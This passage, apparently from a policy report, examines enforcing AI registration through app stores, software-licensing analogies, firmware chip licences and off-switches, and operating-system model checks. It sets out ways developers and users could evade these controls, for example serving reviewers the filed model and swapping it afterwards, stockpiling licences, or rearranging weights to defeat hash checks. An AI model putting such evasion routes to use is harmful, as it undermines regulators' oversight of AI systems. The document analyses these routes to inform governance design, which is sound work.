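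The most detailed duties concern AI companions, which simulate a personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes Chinese rules that took effect on 15 July 2026. Before listing a companion app, a store must verify its safety assessment and filing. The provider must carry out one assessment before launch and another when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Because the first assessment happens before launch, it doesn't have to wait until the app has enough users, and stores can tell from their download counts when another is probably due.

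The rules exclude services for learning, so the study assistant would not need a companion assessment unless it also served as a companion. Officials can fine a provider 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for refusing to correct a violation, or up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if someone's life or health has been harmed. For the provider of a successful app, these fines matter much less than removal from the store. Criminal law is a stronger threat. Yin and colleagues report that the founder of one service, Alien Chat, is being prosecuted over pornographic content that its AI generated.

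By the end of October, the regulator had announced one filing for a companion service. Some companion apps may have filed earlier as ordinary chatbots, so this count does not show how many operate without a filing.

### The removals of August 2023

On 1 August 2023, two weeks before the generative AI rules took effect, Apple removed more than 100 apps from its Chinese store. They included ChatGAi Plus, which had ranked ninth among paid apps. Shen's *Apple removes over a hundred ChatGPT-like apps in China* quotes a notice in which Apple told developers that their apps contained "content that is illegal in China". Apple referred them to the deep-synthesis rules and told them to obtain a licence from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

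Those rules had been in force for almost seven months. Apple had listed the apps and kept them available while it was already required to verify them, then removed them all in a day. This is good evidence that a store can act quickly once it decides to, but it does little to show that Apple had been checking the apps.

Spark, a chatbot from the large Chinese company iFlytek, was back in the store by Wednesday morning. The company told investors only that the app had been updated. A quick return is desirable after a mistake or a missing document, but outsiders could not tell which it was, or whether the update had changed the model. A smaller developer that depended on a foreign model would have found it much harder to fix the problem overnight.

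### Unregistered services still on offer

Chinese officials keep finding services that should be on the list but are not. The targets of a national campaign in April 2025 included unregistered AI services, according to the China Media Project. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reports that the city's authorities took down about 2,700 AI agents in the first weeks. A year later the regulator launched another campaign whose targets again included missing filings, and in June 2026 it opened a channel for the public to report violations.

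By July 2026 the new campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). That is over six times the number of entries on the list, but the total also covers weak content filters, missing labels and other offences, and the regulator did not say how many products lacked a filing. It is also unclear whether all of them were removed, because the Chinese verb means roughly "dealt with", though MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) translates it as removal. In the second phase, authorities removed or penalised another 2,400 apps, according to a summary in the OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026).

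Xinhua also reported that Huawei responded to the campaign by adding a special review of AI filings and labels to its app store. The duty to verify filings was by then over three years old. Huawei may have checked less systematically before, but if a leading store could still add a dedicated check in 2026, "registered systems only" had been an incomplete description of what the stores did.

A check of filings also misses other violations. In spring 2025 a government cybersecurity centre found that 35 apps in Tencent's app store, Yingyongbao, had collected personal data illegally. They included two of the country's best-known chatbots, according to OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025). Labels have had mixed results too. In June 2026 a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab still found many clearly AI-generated videos without labels on two large platforms, WeChat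 and Rednote. The apps that made them may have passed review with their paperwork in order, since users can remove the hidden record from an image by taking a screenshot.

### Stores outside China

Australia has considered using app stores to enforce its AI rules without first creating a list. From 9 March 2026, AI services there had to keep minors away from restricted content or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. Shortly before the deadline, Reuters examined the 50 most popular text-based AI products and found that nine had introduced or announced age checks, 11 had chosen blanket filters or planned to block all Australians, and 30 had taken no visible steps. Australia's eSafety Commissioner warned that it could use its full powers, including against "gatekeeper services such as search engines and app stores". Gadget Hacks' *Australia Forces Apple to Block AI Apps Without Age Checks* relays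 these findings and, despite its headline, describes a threat rather than an order.

The threat makes sense as a response to 30 companies that had done nothing, especially if many had no Australian office to fine. But it would give app stores a harder job than China does. Australian stores would have to judge whether a chatbot's age check was good enough, rather than look up a number as Chinese reviewers can, unless the regulator told them which apps to refuse.

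Data protection authorities have used the stores against a single app, the chatbot from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores in January 2025 while the Italian authority was questioning the company about personal data. In February South Korea's authority announced that DeepSeek had suspended new downloads there, and the app returned in late April. In June Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, under an EU procedure that left the two companies to assess the complaint. These authorities relied on general data protection law, whereas the US Congress had passed a law in 2024 that named TikTok.

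Suspending downloads of DeepSeek's app had a limited effect in South Korea. People who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone could still open DeepSeek's website.

Store checks can miss *nudify* apps, which turn an ordinary photo of someone into a fake nude, because the makers hide what the apps do. In April 2024 Apple removed three image apps after reporters at the news site 404 Media sent it links to them. The apps had looked like ordinary art tools in the store while their makers advertised the undressing elsewhere, so a reviewer who relied on the store page would have seen nothing wrong. A registration number might make the developer easier to trace, but it would not reveal the hidden use. Shanghai's 2025 campaign also had to target one-click undressing tools, despite the checks in Chinese stores.

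Apple and Google also make rules for AI apps without a government order. Since 2024, Google has required apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive results inside the app. In November 2026, Apple announced that any app offering sexual or romantic interaction with a virtual companion must carry an 18+ rating, even if this is a small part of the app. Developers could begin declaring such features on 16 November and must finish by 12 January 2027, according to Tech Times UK's *Apple Cracks Down on AI Girlfriends and Boyfriends With Shock 18+ Rule* (2026). The rule may affect services such as Replika and Character.AI, though Apple has not confirmed their ratings.

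In Australia, Brazil and Singapore, Apple blocks downloads of 18+ apps until it has confirmed that the user is an adult. A rating alone does not block downloads, but in those countries a developer's answer to Apple's new question can determine who is able to download the app. Apple still learns about a companion feature mainly from the developer's declaration, as a Chinese store does under Article 7.

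### What a reviewer can see

Suppose the study company submits its assistant to a store that checks registrations. The reviewer can see the company's account, the app file, the description and the registration number, and can log in and ask the assistant some questions, but the model is on a server elsewhere.

A short test is likely to miss rare faults. If an assistant gives a harmful answer to one question in 200, and the reviewer has time to ask 20, the chance of seeing at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 10%. The developer can also recognise the test easily, because reviewers usually log in with an account that the developer has set up for them. It could use the filed model for that account and a different model for everyone else.

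After approval, the company can also swap the model on its server. The number on the product page is still genuine, and the store gets no new version to review. Apple asks for its new declarations when a developer submits an update or changes its age-rating answers, but a change on the server requires neither. China's companion rules require a new assessment when new technology significantly changes the service, but that duty falls on the provider, so the store may never learn of a change the provider fails to report.

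Bit Wise found signs that Chinese officials stay in contact with providers after launch, which is probably a better safeguard than the original review. A store could similarly test popular apps at random intervals from ordinary accounts. This would catch careless substitutions but take far more staff time than looking up a number.

An app store can check more when the model runs on the phone itself. If the weights come with the app, the store can compute their hash and detect when they change. Chinese companies completed filings for ten services that run on the phone between July and October 2026. Most popular assistants are too large to run on a phone and will stay on servers for some time.

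The study company could also skip the stores and offer its assistant as a website. An iPhone user can add a website to the home screen, where its icon looks much like an app's, and Apple does not review it. The Australian regulator mentioned search engines, which suggests that it had this workaround in mind, but a search engine can only make a site harder to find. China's filing duty applies to the service and not just the app, so a Chinese company must file its website too. Foreign sites are harder to control. The Oxford China Policy Lab notes that people in China use *VPNs*, which route their traffic through another country, to reach the overseas version of ByteDance's video generator Seedance 2.0. That version leaves out the visible AI label by default.

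## What software licensing shows about control by permission

An app store checks an app before anyone downloads it and has little control over the copy afterwards. Software sellers have spent decades trying to keep control over the copies they sell by writing programs that run only with the seller's permission. Some researchers want AI chips to work the same way.

### From licence keys to subscriptions

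A *licence key* is a string of characters that the buyer types in during installation and the program checks with a formula. Windows 95 accepted a retail key if its last seven digits added up to a multiple of seven and it met a few other conditions, so 111-1111111 worked. Anyone who knew the formula could invent keys. Sellers later signed their keys cryptographically to prevent this, but many people could still share one genuine key.

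*Online activation* limits the sharing of product keys. When Microsoft brought it to Windows XP in 2001, the computer sent Microsoft the product key and a code calculated from the computer's hardware. Microsoft's server stored both and returned a confirmation, but it could refuse a key that had been used on too many computers. Customers who replaced several parts at once sometimes had to activate Windows again.

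Businesses often buy *floating licences* instead. A firm with 200 engineers might pay for 50 seats of a design program. Whenever an engineer opens the program, it requests a seat from a *licence server* on the firm's network. If all 50 seats are in use, the engineer has to wait until the server takes one back, which it does when someone closes the program or their computer drops off the network.

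With a *subscription*, permission has an end date. The program contacts the seller regularly and stops working if the customer has stopped paying. Most sellers let the program run offline for a period, so that a customer on a long flight can keep working. A longer period is more convenient, but it also lets a customer use the program for longer after the seller has withdrawn permission.

Sellers also rely on contracts. Business licences often allow an *audit*, in which the seller counts the installed copies and charges for any excess. Audits work because a company has records, money and employees who might report violations. Even so, *Software Management* (2018), a survey by BSA, the software industry's trade association, found that 54% of IT chiefs had a written policy on using licensed software but only 35% of workers knew of one.

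The most secure method is to keep the program on the seller's own server, so that customers never receive a copy. Developers of closed AI models already do this, and can cut off a user by closing their account.

### Copy protection and the law behind it

*Digital rights management* (DRM) is technology that restricts what buyers can do with their copies. Typically, the seller encrypts the file, and an approved program decrypts it under certain conditions. This is vulnerable because the decryption has to happen on the customer's own device. If one expert extracts an unprotected copy and publishes it, others can use it without any technical skill.

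In 1998 the US Congress added legal protection for such locks. Section 1201 of the copyright act forbids people to bypass a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, or to distribute tools made for that purpose. A copyright owner can claim $200 to $2,500 for each violation, and someone who breaks the law wilfully for profit can go to prison.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress decides on exemptions that let people bypass digital locks, for example to repair a tractor or test a device's security. The exemptions generally do not cover distributing the tools, so a farmer may have the right to break a lock but no lawful way to buy the software needed to do it.

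In 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused an exemption for researchers who test generative AI for bias and other faults. The Copyright Office had concluded that companies' terms of use and account bans hindered this research more than section 1201's ban on bypassing digital locks. If a government made it illegal to bypass an AI licence check, it would have to decide whether to exempt safety researchers.

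### How much software is unlicensed

BSA and the market research firm IDC estimated what share of the software installed on personal computers was unlicensed:

| | 2011 | 2013 | 2015 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 42% | 43% | 39% | 37% |
| United States | 19% | 18% | 17% | 15% |
| United Kingdom | 26% | 24% | 22% | 21% |
| India | 63% | 60% | 58% | 56% |
| China | 77% | 74% | 70% | 66% |
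| Libya | 90% | 89% | 90% | 90% |

BSA represents software companies and uses these figures to argue for stronger enforcement, so it has an interest in high numbers. IDC estimated the number of unlicensed copies indirectly. BSA's *Methodology* explains that IDC used surveys to estimate how many programs people had installed, then subtracted the estimated number of legitimate copies, which it calculated by dividing the industry's revenue by an average price.

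This method is very sensitive to the average price used. In a country with 100 million installed programs and $3.15 billion in software revenue, an average price of $50 implies that 63 million programs are legitimate and 37% are unlicensed. If the true average is $45, 70 million are legitimate and the unlicensed share is 30%. That difference is larger than the decline in the worldwide unlicensed rate from 2011 to 2017.

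The estimates also leave out phones, tablets and servers. More recent European research tracks visits to pirate sites instead. The series described in *Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union* (Bornas Cayuela, 2026) has included software since 2021. Those visits indicate interest in pirated software, but not what share of installed copies is unlicensed.

Differences between countries are more informative than the world rate of unlicensed software. In 2017, an estimated 66% of software in China was unlicensed, compared with 15% in the United States, although users in both countries installed many of the same programs with the same activation checks. Incomes, prices and the risk of a penalty probably account for much of the difference. Activation seems to work best on people who can afford the software and have reason to fear a penalty.

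### Does copy protection raise sales?

Some of the best evidence comes from Denuvo, a product that makes the DRM on computer games harder to remove. The researcher William Volckmann studied 86 Denuvo-protected games released on Steam from 2014 to 2022. According to WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024), a game that pirates cracked in its first week earned about 20% less than it would have if the protection had held. A game lost about 5% if it was cracked after six weeks and almost nothing after twelve.

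Most publishers keep their sales figures private, so Volckmann estimated sales from new user reviews and player numbers, as KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* notes. His percentages are therefore approximate. He saw little reason to keep Denuvo for more than three months. Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* reports that he also acknowledged that players dislike its technical side effects.

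In music, by contrast, the economist Laurina Zhang found that digital sales rose by about 10% when record companies removed DRM from their downloads. Less popular albums gained about 30%, while the best-selling ones gained nothing. Sharing may have helped listeners find music they had not heard of. Copy protection therefore seems to pay when a product earns most of its money soon after release and its buyers already know they want it.

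### When the server fails or closes

Activation also puts paying customers at risk. In August 2007, faulty Microsoft servers labeled genuine copies of Windows as counterfeit for about 19 hours. Microsoft said the fault affected fewer than 12,000 computers, and their owners could fix the problem by repeating the check.

Closing a server can do more lasting damage. In 2008 Microsoft announced that it would stop issuing the keys that customers of its closed MSN Music store needed to play their songs on a new computer. After protests, it promised to keep the servers running until at least the end of 2011. Ubisoft shut down the servers for its racing game The Crew in March 2024, and people who had bought the game could no longer play it, even by themselves.

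A program that needs fresh permission from a server stops working when the server does, whatever the reason, even if its customers have broken no rule. The alternative is a program that runs until it receives an order to stop, but a user can defeat that by disconnecting it from the internet. An AI regulator would face the same choice, and losing access could do much more harm to a hospital that depended on a licensed AI system than to the customers of a racing game.

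### Licences on model weights

Developers of open-weight models often attach licence terms. Meta's licence for Llama 3, for example, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, and its use policy forbids weapons development. But the weights usually contain no mechanism to enforce such terms, and Llama 3 runs just as well for someone who ignores them.

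Some developers use a *gated download*. The user logs in to a site such as Hugging Face, accepts the terms and gives contact details, and sometimes the developer must approve each request. This creates a record of who received the first copies. In February 2023, Meta offered the original Llama only to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown notices but could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

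Someone who downloads a leaked copy of a model's weights has never agreed to the licence, so a contract claim against them would be weak. Copyright would bind them without an agreement, but it is unsettled whether weights, which are numbers learned in training, can be copyrighted in the United States. If they cannot be, section 1201 would not protect a lock on the weights either, because it covers only copyrighted works.

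Licence terms are more useful against established companies. If the study company built its maths assistant on a model whose licence banned use by children, a school could ask to see the licence and the model's developer could sue the company. But the developer chooses the terms, and a government that wanted stricter ones would have to require them. DeepSeek, for example, released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including modification and resale.

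### A licence that a chip has to renew

Weights are easy to copy, but chips are not. Several researchers have therefore proposed *offline licensing*, in which an AI chip works only while it has a valid digital licence. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a version that a manufacturer could add to existing chips by updating their *firmware*, the built-in software that controls the hardware. It would work as follows:

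1. The owner sends a regulator the chip's identity number and any details the regulator requires, such as the chip's location and purpose.
2. If the regulator approves, it issues a small file containing the chip's number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. The regulator signs the file with a secret key.
3. When the chip starts, its firmware verifies the signature and the chip's number. It also checks that the licence number is higher than any it has already used.
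4. The chip records the licence as used and deducts clock cycles from the allowance as it works.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops until it receives another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100, that lasts just under a week. The owner can deliver the licence file on a storage device, so the chip does not need an internet connection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the scheme a "pause button" because governments could stop renewing licences if a chip moved to a prohibited country or AI development became too dangerous.

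An owner could weaken the pause by saving up licences. A laboratory with a year's supply could keep working for a year after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that the regulator grant new licences only after receiving signed proof from the chip that it has used its old ones. The chip also needs memory that nobody can reset, or the owner could use the same licence twice. Existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits of such memory. If each weekly licence permanently used up one bit, 100 bits would last less than two years.

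Firmware is also vulnerable to someone who can tamper with the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each new chip. Every block would control some essential operation and verify its own licences. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would occupy about 0.5% of an H100-sized chip.

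Each block would generate a random number, and a licence would be valid only for that number, so nobody could reuse or stockpile it. In one of Petrie's calculations, the licensing service would have to sign about 23,000 licences a second to supply a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, at two licences per block per day. If the service lost its connection, the chips would stop when their licences ran out. Petrie recommends making licences valid for days and having a plan to deliver them by satellite or by hand.

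Anyone who stole the secret signing key could issue unlimited licences, and anyone who destroyed every copy would eventually disable all the chips. Requiring several regulators to sign each licence makes theft harder. It also affects who is in charge, because *Resourced Authority* (2026) points out that whoever holds the key governs the chips. Ansari expects many states to reject a system that lets another country switch off their computers. A proposal to require several countries' consent might reassure them, but nobody has worked it out in detail.

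The simplest form of the licence only counts clock cycles, so a regulator could use it to stop a whole laboratory but not to stop only one unregistered model.

### What companies have built so far

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites Intel On Demand as a chip-licensing system already in commercial use. Intel sold server processors with some features locked, and customers paid to unlock them. Intel has since apparently abandoned the scheme. It archived the program's public code in November 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* found no sign of the scheme on newer processors.

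Buyers resisted Intel's lock because, as TechRadar's *Widely panned is an understatement* observes, they expect to be able to use all the hardware they have paid for. Nobody reported that hackers had defeated the lock. A government could overcome buyers' resistance by making licences compulsory, or by letting chipmakers sell licensed chips to customers who could not otherwise buy them.

In 2021 Nvidia introduced a less secure restriction, which limited how fast some of its gaming chips could mine cryptocurrency. Within weeks, the company accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from one model, and in 2022 a mining company published software that bypassed it on others. Petrie argues that an AI chip licence would be simpler to build, because the chip would not have to distinguish between kinds of work. But Nvidia's experience supports his warning that a single faulty release can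 undo the protection, unless the chip also blocks that version once it is replaced.

Some of the parts needed for firmware licensing exist. Nvidia's documents say that the H100 checks its firmware before starting and rejects older versions. In 2024 Petrie thought a firmware licence could be ready within a year. Two years later, Ansari wrote that off-switches built into chips still had no working prototypes. He cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years before enough of the chips were in use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) accepts that chips already in use would stay outside the system for a long time, but argues that their share would shrink as licensed ones replaced them.

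US lawmakers are considering a more modest step, the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check where advanced chips are, through inspections, statements by their owners or signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him it could implement them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). A licensing authority could use a location check to decide whether to renew a license, though the check itself would not stop a chip from working.

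### How many failures a rule can survive

Software companies prosper despite widespread copying. BSA valued the unlicensed software installed in 2017 at $46.3 billion, but the companies lost less than that because many of those users would never have paid. A safety rule for model weights has much less room for error, because after one leak anyone can make more copies. If a developer gives a dangerous model to 5,000 approved users, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking it, the expected number of leaks is five, and the chance that nobody leaks it is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7%.

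Delay is also worth less to a regulator than to a publisher. Twelve weeks of protection from Denuvo can be enough for a game because games earn so much of their money early. Twelve weeks might give software companies time to fix flaws that a new model could exploit, but the model could still do harm afterwards. The people trying to break the protection may also be better funded than those who crack games. Petrie designed the security blocks to withstand a secret project with a budget of $1 billion.

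The comparison with commercial licensing works better for chips, because each stolen or unlocked chip adds only a little computing power. A developer running 100 unlocked H100s for 90 days at 40% of peak speed could perform about 3 × 10^23 operations, or 0.3% of a 10^26 FLOP training run. Petrie therefore aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. That could protect a rule about very large training runs, but not a ban on running a particular model, because someone with a leaked copy of the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example could run it on ten chips.

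## Operating systems that refuse unapproved software

Someone who runs a leaked model on ten chips still needs an operating system to start the program that loads it. Phones and many PCs already block programs that lack an approved signature, so a government could try to make them block unregistered AI models too. This would be difficult because the signature checks apply to programs, and a model's weights are data that a program loads.

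### How a device refuses a program

The checks begin before the operating system loads. In *secure boot*, each piece of software that starts the device verifies the signature on the next piece before running it. On an iPhone, the first piece contains Apple's public key and is stored in memory that nobody can rewrite after manufacture. If someone has altered the operating system, its signature no longer matches and the phone won't start it. Without secure boot, an owner could remove any later check by installing an operating system that lacked it.

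PCs use a looser version. The firmware holds a list of trusted keys, usually including Microsoft's, and a list of boot programs it must refuse. Most owners can switch secure boot off. Many versions of Linux, a free operating system that anyone may modify, can start while secure boot is on only because Microsoft has signed a small program that loads them. In August 2024 a Windows update that blocked old, vulnerable boot programs also stopped Linux from starting on some computers with both systems installed.

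Once the operating system is running, it checks apps' code signatures. A processor distinguishes memory that holds data from memory that holds instructions, and the operating system decides which is which. An iPhone generally lets memory hold instructions only if the code is signed with a certificate that Apple accepts. Every app has to pass this check, whatever it does and wherever it came from.

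Macs can run apps from outside Apple's store, but by default they require *notarisation*. The developer sends the app to Apple, which scans it automatically for malware and issues a digital ticket that the Mac checks for when the user first opens the app. The scan takes minutes and does not assess what the app is for. It can also miss malware. In August 2020 security researchers found that Apple had notarised Shlayer, a common piece of Mac adware. Apple withdrew its approval, but within days its distributors were circulating newly notarised copies.

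Apple can disable software after release by revoking the developer's certificate. In January 2019 it revoked Facebook's certificate for staff apps, because Facebook had also used it to distribute an app that collected data from members of the public. Facebook's internal iPhone apps stopped working as well, since they shared the certificate. A regulator that revoked a developer's key over one dangerous model would also disable every other model signed with that key.

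Revocation also depends on a server. On 12 November 2020 Apple's certificate server slowed down, and Macs around the world took minutes to open ordinary apps. Macs that were offline opened them normally, because macOS skipped the revocation check when it could not reach Apple.

Windows gives the owner more control. It warns about unfamiliar downloads, but the user can usually run them anyway. It is stricter about *drivers*, the software that operates hardware such as graphics chips. Modern versions normally refuse new drivers that Microsoft has not signed. A company can also restrict its employees' PCs to an allow-list of programs. This may annoy employees, but the company owns the computers and can quickly add programs to the list.

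### Google's check on Android developers

Android phones have long let owners install apps from almost anywhere after accepting a warning. Google has now added an identity check for developers. Since 30 September 2026, certified phones in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand have required apps from participating stores to come from verified developers (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). Google certifies phones to carry its own apps, so Huawei phones without Google's services are unaffected. Google will expand the programme worldwide from January 2027 and eventually cover every source of apps (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*).

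A developer gives Google a legal name and contact details, usually with an identity document, and registers each app's name and signing key. A service on the phone then checks whether a verified developer has registered the app. Some Brazilians were puzzled when the service appeared on their phones before the launch, and *'Android Developer Verifier' apareceu no celular?* (Batista, 2026) explained that it came from Google. Google compares the check to an airport ID check, which is separate from bag screening. Like New York's list of developers, the check would identify the company behind the study assistant but not the model the assistant uses.

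Google's main justification for the identity check is malware. In 2025 it said it had found over 50 times more malware from apps downloaded from the internet than from apps on its Play Store. That figure doesn't measure how much malware an identity check would prevent, because criminals can use somebody else's identity.

F-Droid, a volunteer-run store for free software, warned in September 2025 that the plan would end the project because it could not force thousands of developers to register with Google and did not want to claim their apps' names for itself. Other critics objected that developers would need one American company's permission even to distribute apps outside its store. Some governments share that worry. Russia has begun preparing for Google to use verification against Russian apps, although Google has announced no such plan (Udinmwen, 2026, *Russia is preparing for a possible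 restriction that Google has not announced*).

Google made two main concessions. Students and hobbyists can get a free account without an identity document if they share their apps with no more than 20 devices. Experienced users can install unregistered apps through an "advanced flow", which requires them to turn on developer settings, confirm that nobody is pressuring them, restart the phone and wait. The wait lasts a day, according to the headline of PlayGround.ru's *Google ввела проверку разработчиков Android* (2026). A scammer urging a victim over the phone to install an app immediately will struggle to keep up the pressure for that long.

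These changes address much of the complaint about personal freedom, though a small store still loses users if its apps take a day to install. They also make the check a delay rather than a ban. A registry could use the same delay to keep people from accidentally installing a dubious AI app, but someone who wanted an unregistered model would wait a day and install it.

### What a check on AI models would do

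Suppose a student downloads an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each, to run on a laptop. The file takes up 4 gigabytes. A check could work as follows:

1. A program asks the operating system to open the file, and the system recognises it as a model.
2. The system computes the file's hash and verifies the developer's signature.
3. It looks for the hash in the registry.
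4. If it finds a valid entry, it gives the program the file. Otherwise it refuses or shows a warning.

Most of this is easy. A recent laptop can hash about 2 gigabytes a second, so the student would wait two seconds, and the system could save the result. A 200-gigabyte model would take less than two minutes. The laptop would not need to contact the registry each time, because it could keep a copy of the list, and 100,000 hashes of 32 bytes each take up only 3.2 megabytes. If it downloaded a new list every day, a withdrawn model would stop working within a day on any laptop that stayed online.

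Recognising the model is the hard part. An operating system can check every program because programs need its permission to run. Weights don't need that permission because a program reads them as data, just as it reads a photograph or a spreadsheet. Files in GGUF, a popular format for models on personal computers, begin with the letters "GGUF", but a user could change those letters and still read the file with a slightly modified program. The system could not refuse every large file it failed to recognise, because that would also block home videos and company databases.

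An operating system would therefore have to check the model at some point after opening the file, or control which programs could read it.

### Three places to put the check

The check could go in every program that runs AI models. The makers of popular programs could add it with little effort, as could the makers of operating systems, whose built-in AI features many apps use. This would cover most people who never change their settings, with little inconvenience to anyone else. But a program that runs a model can be very simple. In 2023 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published one of about 700 lines, and the programmer Ishan Anand has built a small version of GPT-2 in an Excel spreadsheet. A law that covered every program *able* to process weights would therefore apply to Excel and all the common programming languages, while one limited to programs made for AI would not cover a student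 who copied Karpathy's code. Many of the popular programs are also open source, so a user could delete the check.

A graphics chip's driver passes calculations from programs to the chip, so a check for banned AI models in the driver would cover many programs at once. But the driver receives only blocks of numbers and instructions to multiply them, without the file they came from, so it can't easily distinguish an AI model from a game, video editor or weather simulation that sends similar work. It could compare large blocks with the hashes of banned models, but a program could defeat this by splitting or rearranging the numbers. If the driver refused any heavy calculation it did not recognise, it would block a lot of scientific work.

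A small model can also run without a graphics chip. To produce each token, the computer has to read roughly the whole model from memory. A laptop that reads 100 gigabytes a second can read a 4-gigabyte model 25 times a second. Its main processor could therefore produce up to about 25 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

If a computer ran only approved programs, whoever approves them could require each one to check the models it loads. iPhones come closest to this today. This restriction would also have to cover approved programs that run other people's code, such as web browsers, because a web page can download a model and run it. Even Apple makes an exception for learners by letting anyone with a free account install their own app on their iPhone for a week at a time.

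On desktop computers, refusing unapproved software would block a great deal of ordinary work. A programmer may create dozens of slightly different programs in a day, scientists write short scripts to analyse their data, and accountants write macros, and all of these would be unapproved. An exemption for programmers would help, but anyone who wanted to run an unregistered model could claim it. Secure boot would also have to be compulsory.

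| Where the check is | How someone could avoid it | Cost to ordinary computing |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that run models | Use or write another program | Low, unless the law covers general tools |
| Chip drivers | Rearrange the numbers or use the main processor | Slower chips and wrongly blocked games or research |
| A ban on unapproved programs | Obtain a programmer's exemption or use an older computer | Nobody can freely write or install software |

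Lawmakers have already faced this problem with content filters. South Carolina considered a bill that would have required devices to include a filter that could block obscene material. In Educated Guesswork's *How not to mandate device-based age assurance*, the internet engineer Eric Rescorla objects that nobody knows how to build such a filter. A device runs software from many developers, and the operating system cannot control what all of it shows unless it also restricts what people install. Utah passed a narrower law, which covers only browsers and search engines that the manufacturer owns or controls. Manufacturers can comply, but a teenager can avoid the filter by downloading another browser. Similarly, manufacturers could check the models used by the operating system's own AI features, but users could avoid that check by installing other AI software.

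Any of these checks would also take years to reach everyone. Android 9, released in 2018, still has about 4% of the Android market, and Educated Guesswork estimates that over 40% of Android devices run versions that no longer receive security updates. People could keep an old computer to run unregistered models, and a ban would give them a reason to.

### California's age signal

No government requires operating systems to check AI models. The closest legal test is California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. In late November 2026, it was still due to take effect on 1 January 2027 (Alajaji 2026, *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect*).

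When someone sets up an account on a device, the operating system must ask for the main user's age or date of birth. It then sends apps and app stores a signal that places the user in one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. A developer must request the signal when a user downloads and opens the app, and must normally treat it as the best evidence of the user's age. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) gives companies until 1 July 2027 to do the same for devices that people set up before the law took effect.

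The state's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. If an operating-system maker negligently failed to provide the signal for 10,000 children, the penalty could reach $25 million. But a maker that tries in good faith to comply is not liable if the signal is wrong or an app developer misuses it.

The act requires far less than a model check would. Nobody verifies the age that a parent or child enters, and the operating system doesn't have to block anything. It only passes the claim to the app, which decides what to do. MediaPost's *Newsom Signs California Age 'Assurance' Law* reported that Google and Meta supported the bill, which requires no parental consent for downloads. An equivalent law for AI might have the operating system tell an app whether a model is registered and let the app decide what to do. Companies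 could comply with that, but a program built to run unregistered models would run them anyway.

Colorado will also require operating systems to collect users' ages, according to *Your phone or computer may soon ask how old you are* (Bradbury, 2026). An Illinois act requires device makers to collect users' age brackets but leaves apps to act on them (Rudra, 2026, *Illinois Just Told Every Operating System to Start Reporting Your Kid's Age*). In July 2026, two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced a federal bill aimed at operating-system makers (The Jewish Press, *Bill to Protect Children Online Through New Age-Reporting Requirements*). Britain also plans to legislate for child-safety controls on devices, according to *Device-level child safety controls to be legislated in UK as deadline expires* (McConvey, 2026).

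### The Texas law in court

Texas went further than California. Its App Store Accountability Act, SB 2420, requires app stores to verify every user's age and to block anyone under 18 from downloading an app or making an in-app purchase without a parent's consent. Utah and Louisiana have passed similar laws.

In December 2025 Robert Pitman, a federal judge in Austin, blocked the Texas law before it took effect. He found that it probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and compared it to making every bookstore check each customer's age at the door. He applied *strict scrutiny*, a test few laws pass, which requires a state to show that it has chosen the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling aim.

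On 4 June, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let Texas enforce its app age verification law while the case continues (*Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton*, 2026). The judges reasoned that an app listing proposes a commercial transaction even when the app is free, because users give their data in exchange. On that view, the state needs only a "reasonable fit" between the law and an important aim. The judges added that the law might not regulate speech at all. The Supreme Court declined to intervene on 6 July and gave no reasons, according to *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect* (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026).

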